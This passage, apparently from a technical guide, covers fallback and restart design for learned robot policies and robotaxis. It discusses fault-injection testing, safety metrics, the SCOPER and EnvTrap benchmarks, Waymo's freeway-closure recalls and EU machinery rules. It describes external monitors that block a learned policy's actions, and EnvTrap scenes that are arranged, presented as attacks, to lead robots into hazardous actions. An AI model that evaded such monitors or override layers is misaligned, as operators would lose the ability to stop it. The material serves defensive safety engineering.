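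ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires a manual reset to be a deliberate action on a separate device. The reset works only if all the safety functions are working, and it must not start any movement, only allow the machine to accept a separate start command. The reset button should be outside the danger zone, where the person using it can see that nobody is inside. Under European machinery law, releasing an emergency stop button may similarly permit a restart but must not cause one.

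UN Regulation 157 treats two kinds of stop differently. After emergency braking, the system stays on, and the car may drive off again by itself once the danger has gone. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system switches off, the car must not move without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. The distinction makes sense because the system can observe when the hazard that triggered emergency braking has gone. A minimal risk manoeuvre means that either the system has a problem or the driver didn't respond, and stopping the car doesn't by itself resolve either problem.

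The same reasoning gives a general rule for who may authorise a restart.

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart the machine |
|---|---|
| A person or object was in the way, without contact, and the sensors show that the path is clear | The machine, after a short delay |
| A known outside cause, such as a lost network connection, has ended | A remote or on-site person |
| An internal fault, a spill, repeated failures or any unexplained contact | A person at the machine, after an inspection |
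| One cause stopped many machines | The operations team, a few machines at a time |

An automatic restart is dangerous in the third row because the warning signal can disappear while the hazard remains. A loose camera cable may work again for a minute, or the software may not detect a person under the car, as in the Cruise crash. Someone may also have started to repair or unload the machine, assuming it would stay still.

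Before a restart, a person or an automated system has to check that the cause of the stop is known and gone, that the machine and its load are undamaged, that nobody is within reach, and that the monitors and the fallback work. If the machine runs a learned policy, the software should also delete any actions still queued from before the stop and have the policy plan again from a new image. Otherwise the robot could act on a scene from several minutes ago. The software should keep its counts of failed attempts through the reset, just as it does through a software restart.

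The authority to restart should also lie outside the learned model. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* puts human override and recovery in a separate software layer that can apply its rules whatever the model proposes. In simulated cases where conditions had drifted, this layer cut the share in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22%. The remaining 22% is a good reason to have a person inspect the machine after serious stops.

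### The drink robot in the corridor

Suppose the drink robot's camera freezes halfway along the corridor. The braking program stops the robot gently, locks the arm and sends a message to staff. The robot is now at a standstill with a hot drink in its gripper, and its earlier design allowed it to drive on after a single staff release. Separating the reset from the restart gives a safer version:

```
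held  --[reset pressed AND all checks pass]--> ready
ready --[start pressed]----------------------> carrying
ready --[a check fails OR 60 s pass]---------> held
```

The brakes stay on in both "held" and "ready". The 60 s limit prevents someone from resetting the robot and leaving it for a passer-by to start.

A staff member usually takes about five minutes to arrive. If nobody has confirmed the message after two minutes, the robot alerts a second person, turns on a light and plays a quiet sound to warn people in the corridor. It doesn't try to move, but anyone can still use the separate switch to unlock the wheels and push it aside, for example during a fire alarm.

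The staff member first takes the cup out of the gripper so that a mistake during the restart can't scald anyone. They then look for a spill, check the lens and the cable, and press the reset button on the back of the robot, where they can see the corridor ahead. The robot tests its brakes and scanner and checks that the camera has delivered fresh frames for 10 s in a row. The start button doesn't work until these checks pass. The VLA plans from a new image, and a separate program limits the speed to 0.6 m/s for the rest of the trip in case the fault returns.

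If the robot stopped gently for someone who then walked away, it can skip this procedure and continue by itself after the scanner has shown nobody ahead within 7 m for 2 s. After a hard stop it has to wait for a staff member, even if the corridor looks clear, because there may be hot liquid on the floor, which the scanner can't detect.

If the building has twenty such robots and a software update freezes all their cameras, one staff member spending five minutes on each would need 100 minutes to release them. The robots' shared control program should therefore treat a second frozen camera within ten minutes as a fleet problem. It can then tell staff to expect more stops and park the other robots at the side of the corridor while their VLAs still have live camera images to steer by.

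## Testing the fallback and learning from failures in service

The drink robot may go weeks without a hard stop, so a loose brake cable or a wrong threshold could go unnoticed until the robot has to stop for someone stepping out of a door. The team therefore has to trigger the fallback on purpose, usually through *fault injection*, which means introducing faults such as a frozen camera or a drained battery and checking how the robot responds.

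### Five tests, in order

The tests start with single parts and end with the whole machine, because a failure is easier to trace when the team has already tested the parts involved.

**1. Each monitor alone.** The team feeds a monitor recorded or artificial signals and compares its output with answers written down beforehand. For the drink robot's stale-frame monitor, the list could look like this:

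| Signal | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Newest frame is 0.4 s old | None |
| Newest frame is 0.6 s old | Halt |
| No frames arrive | Halt |
| The same picture keeps arriving with new time stamps | Halt |
| A time stamp lies in the future | Halt |

A monitor that only reads time stamps fails the fourth test. The first test is just as necessary, because a monitor that always triggers a halt would pass the other four.

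**2. Testing each fault on the whole machine.** *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests injecting sensor bias, wrong time stamps, processing delays, weakened motors, network loss, low power, overheating and software crashes. The team can begin in simulation, then use the real robot with cold water in the cup and a foam dummy on a rail. It should inject each fault at several points in the delivery, since a camera that freezes in a turn is a bigger problem than one that freezes in a straight corridor. Even if the log reads "halt triggered", the test passes only if the wheels stop, the arm locks and the robot stays put until someone releases it.

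**3. Faults in pairs.** Twelve faults make 66 pairs, or 132 if the order in which they occur matters. The team can start with pairs that involve the same part or call for different responses, such as a low battery (drive to the charger) and a frozen camera (stop). Testing pairs also reveals faults that do no harm alone, such as wheel sensors that report too low a speed, which may matter only when the robot has to stop for another reason.

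**4. Faults during the fallback.** The team starts a terminal action and then causes another problem. It can disconnect the scanner halfway through braking, move the dummy, restart the computer, or have the VLA command full speed to check that none of its commands reach a motor. The test should continue for several minutes after the machine stops. In the Cruise crash, the car stopped and then dragged a woman as it tried to pull over, so a test that ended when the car first stopped would have missed this failure.

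**5. The full response time on the real machine.** A separate video camera can measure this by filming both the dummy and the wheels. The robot's own log misses any delay before the software registers the event. Suppose the delay before the wheels slow averages 0.35 s, within the assumed 0.4 s, but is occasionally 0.7 s when the VLA overloads the processor. At 0.7 s, a hard stop takes 3.28 m instead of 2.44 m, and a person who steps out 3 m ahead is no longer safe. If one stop in 100 is this slow, 50 tests have a 39% chance of including one, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. The team should run them with a busy processor, a low battery and the smoothest floor the robot will meet.

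### What to measure

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts every trial into one of four outcomes. A *safe success* completes the task without an unacceptable violation, and a *safe failure* leaves it unfinished but harms nobody. An *unsafe success* completes the task through a violation, for instance by brushing past someone on the way. An *unsafe failure* does harm and leaves the task unfinished. The main measure is the safe-success rate:

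safe-success rate = safe successes / all trials

Four more measures describe the fallback itself.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| False stops | Halts with no hazard present, as a share of trials that needed no halt |
| Missed triggers | Trials in which a condition called for a halt but no monitor ordered one, as a share of trials that needed a halt |
| Use of each fallback step | Share of trials that reach it, such as a speed limit, a gentle stop, a hard stop or a call to staff |
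| Time to a stable state | Time from the condition becoming true until the machine and its load are at rest, including the slowest case |

Suppose the team runs 200 delivery trials with the drink robot. In 120 of them, nothing calls for a halt. In the other 80, the team creates a condition that calls for one, such as a frozen camera or a dummy in the robot's path. A trial ends when the robot delivers the drink or halts, and it counts as unsafe if the robot touches the dummy or spills the drink on it. For comparison, the table includes the same VLA without monitors or a fallback, and a robot that halts at the start of every trial.

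| | Drink robot | VLA alone | Always halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 110 | 127 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 85 | 3 | 200 |
| Unsafe success | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe failure | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| **Safe-success rate** | 55% | 63.5% | 0% |
| **Unsafe trials** | 2.5% | 35% | 0% |
| **False stops (of 120)** | 8 | 0 | 120 |
| **Missed triggers (of 80)** | 4 | 80 | 0 |

The robot that never delivers a drink ranks first on collision rate alone. The safe-success rate penalises it for not delivering, but ranks the unprotected VLA above the drink robot. The VLA makes no false stops, and it succeeded by luck in 10 of the trials that needed a halt. If the drink robot halted every time it should, it could score at most 60%, because a correct halt counts as a failure to deliver. Reporting ordinary trials separately from those that needed a halt is much clearer. The drink robot delivered safely in 109 of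 the 120 ordinary trials (91%) and halted in time in 74 of the other 80 (93%).

The drink robot's 85 safe failures also need separating into 74 correct, timely halts, 8 false stops, and 3 trials in which the robot took the drink to the wrong room. The wrong-room deliveries are a problem with the VLA. The 5 unsafe trials came from 3 missed triggers and 2 halts that began too late. A fourth missed trigger happened to end in a safe delivery, so a team that counted only accidents would have overlooked it.

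A simulated experiment in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* shows the same problem with collision rates. One version of the system picked its actions at random from those its safety check allowed. It collided in 7% of runs, compared with 18% for the ordinary policy without a check. But it completed only 31% of tasks, against 54%, and got stuck in 22%.

Two hundred trials are also too few to establish that an accident is rare. With 5 unsafe trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. Even with none, it could be as high as 1.5%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show a rate below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 trials under realistic conditions, with no unsafe ones. Small variations of one test add little evidence, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping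 generated test cases by cause.

### SCOPER: recovery from injected failures

A robot that fails after an injected fault might have failed without it. SCOPER, a benchmark of household tasks by Wei and colleagues, checks for this with twin tasks. In 180 of its 870 tasks, something goes wrong at a set point. An object slips from the gripper, a door opens only partway, the robot goes to the wrong object, or a clean dish becomes dirty again. Each of these tasks has a twin with the same scene and starting state but no injected fault.

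The tested models choose the robot's next step, and a fixed program carries it out, so differences between models can't come from clumsy movement. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Success without the event | Success with the event switched on | Success in runs where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 60% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% | 42% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 32% | 45% |
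| Molmo2-ER-4B | 12% | 9% | 16% |

The recovery rate, in the last column, is higher than the rate in the middle column because some runs fail before the event can occur. For example, a cup can't slip if the robot never picks it up. This also makes the drop between the first two columns a poor measure of robustness. Molmo2-ER-4B, a small model made for robots, drops only about 2 percentage points, mainly because its success rate was already so low.

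Qwen3.8-27B's recovery rate rose by 21 points with Wei and colleagues' full controller, which checks the result of each action by comparing images from before and after it. The gain disappeared without that comparison. A designer should therefore test whether the robot recognises a failed step before testing how it recovers.

SCOPER only covers decisions. Its simulator leaves out motor control and the physics of contact, so a high recovery rate does not show that a real gripper could catch a slipping cup in time.

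### EnvTrap: the same actions in a dangerous scene

Sometimes every component works and the danger lies in how ordinary objects are arranged. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with 143 scene templates, each in three versions. In one template, the robot is told to "clear the desk". In the safe version, it can remove an object without harm. In the trap version, that object supports something heavy, which falls when the robot takes the object away. In the control version, the heavy item stands beside the object, so the scene looks as unusual as the trap but removing the object is harmless.

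The team tested five robot policies (four of them VLAs) and two world models, which predict how a scene will develop. On average, the seven models completed the task safely in 85.9% of safe scenes and caused the hazardous outcome in 83.6% of trap scenes. In the control scenes, they caused it in at most 1.4%, so unfamiliar layouts alone don't explain the result. About 86% of their actions were identical in the safe and trap versions.

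Performing the task well did not protect against hazardous outcomes. The VLA π0 had the highest success rate in safe scenes, 95.7%, and also the highest rate of hazardous outcomes in trap scenes, 92.9%. Both VLAs in the initial trials on physical robots showed the same pattern. People who judged a sample of 30 scenes from the images and instructions recognised the hazards with 95.7% balanced accuracy, so these inputs contained the necessary information.

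These results are a serious problem for monitors that read only a policy's commands, because such a monitor can't tell the two scenes apart if the commands are the same in both. Liu and colleagues instead trained a vision-language model to predict a proposed action's consequences from the camera image and block dangerous actions. In simulation, this cut the average rate of hazardous outcomes for the five policies from 83% to 7%, while success in safe scenes fell from 87% to 82%. The model worked almost as well on scene templates it hadn't trained on, though these came from the same benchmark. The check took about 0.17 s, so the robot has to wait for it before starting an action it can't undo.

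Liu and colleagues present the rearranged scenes as attacks, but someone tidying up could create one by accident. An assessor can build similar sets of scenes for any robot. For the drink robot, the trap could be a cable running across the corridor to a full kettle on a side table. In the control scene, the cable is in the same place but isn't attached to anything. If the robot drives over the cable in both scenes, it has probably not taken the kettle into account.

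### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. A fallback can't help if nothing triggers it, and in many of these cases the software had not recognised the closure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
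| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

The first 13 entries had two causes, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. When the responses to two hazards conflict, a car may follow its rules correctly and still swerve into a lane full of workers because the rules rank the hazards in the wrong order. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of entries, but its changes after April did not prevent the entries in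 May.

Waymo described the June remedy in an updated filing with NHTSA in July. The new software recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority. It also slowed the car when the car might be inside one, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo improved how it identified planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

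Slowing down is a sensible feedback action while it is unclear whether the car is in a closed lane. Once the system confirms that it is, the car is outside its operational design domain, and a terminal action is the better choice. Stopping there also has fewer drawbacks than usual because there should be no through traffic, although the car must not block the crew or their vehicles.

The remedy did not prevent at least eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the November filing reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. The October entries began 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed, so a month or two without an entry after a fix is weak evidence that it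 works.

Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo's cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and one that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets.

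Waymo's two November recalls covered 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November it still had no final fix, and the cars were staying off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The other concerned cars that stopped correctly when police directed traffic by hand but then moved off without permission, which is a fault in the restart rule.

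In an earlier Waymo recall, the monitor worked, but the car could adjust its driving when it should have halted. On faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as Waymo's interim remedy. These changes kept cars away from floods but did not change how the cars responded to one.

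A test for closed lanes should therefore vary the cause of the error as well as the surroundings. The team could remove the sign, widen the gaps between cones, leave the closure off the map, add a second hazard beside the cones, and start some tests with the car already inside the zone. Several cars made the same error on the same day. If they arrived one after another, a fleet rule that closed the stretch to all cars after the first entry could have prevented most of the later entries.

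### Records and reports

A company can learn from such events only if it records them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends logging near misses, unsafe successes, unexpected stops, repeated retries and human corrections as well as accidents. Each entry should include the software and hardware versions, what the sensors registered, what the policy proposed, what the machine did, and who or what intervened. The company should also record the machine's operating hours or trips, because a month without incidents is weak evidence of safety if the machine hardly moved.

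The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. This requirement doesn't cover a vehicle that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, a gap that the SAE proposal on unsafe stop locations points out. The designer can close the gap internally by recording where every terminal action ended, how long the vehicle stayed there, who moved it, and whether it could have reached a better place.

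Changes to the machine or its surroundings can invalidate old test results. After a small change, such as a new cable of the same type, the team may only need to repeat the tests that involve that part. A retrained VLA, a heavier payload or a new building requires much more testing. The team should also turn every serious incident into a permanent test, with variations, and run it before each software release.

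### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the European Union's older machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to most robots but not to ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. It includes specific requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", its term for behaviour that can develop through learning, and for machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

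- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these records must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

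If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. This is a good reason to keep safety functions out of the learned policy, as the drink robot's design does. A learned failure detector could still need this assessment if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale, so a manufacturer using such a network should settle the question with an assessment body early.

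The regulation also allows a supervisor to start, stop or move an autonomous mobile machine remotely only if they can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. Someone who releases the drink robot from another floor would therefore need a view of the corridor.

### A checklist for assessors

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
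| Does every hazardous scenario have a monitored condition? | The hazard analysis, and a record of the signal, threshold, response, deadline and authority for each condition |
| Why is it safe to adjust instead of halting? | Proof that the policy's inputs stay reliable, and test results for each degraded mode |
| When does a failed adjustment lead to a halt? | Limits on time and attempts, with a counter outside the policy that survives a restart |
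| Is the fallback safe for this machine, its load and the place where it stops? | Tests with power loss, with a full load and after contact |
| Can the fallback still work if the policy keeps control until the next check? | A calculation with the longest delay, highest speed and weakest braking |
| What do the policy, monitors and fallback share? | A list of shared parts, with the effect of losing each one or receiving a wrong value from it |
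| How often do the monitors miss a hazard or cause a false stop? | Both rates, with the number of trials and the uncertainty |
| Does the policy respond to a dangerous arrangement of ordinary objects? | Matched safe, trap and control scenes |
| What happens if nobody answers a request for help? | A test without an operator, and one with requests from the whole fleet |
| Can the machine restart while the hazard is still there? | A test in which the warning signal disappears but the hazard remains |
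| Which pairs of faults has the team tested, and which faults during the fallback? | The full results, including failed tests |
| What is the slowest response on the real machine? | External video of repeated stops under full computing load |
| What has changed since the tests? | A list of versions, and the tests repeated after each change |
| What has gone wrong in service? | Logs of halts, near misses and stopping places, with the hours or trips they cover |
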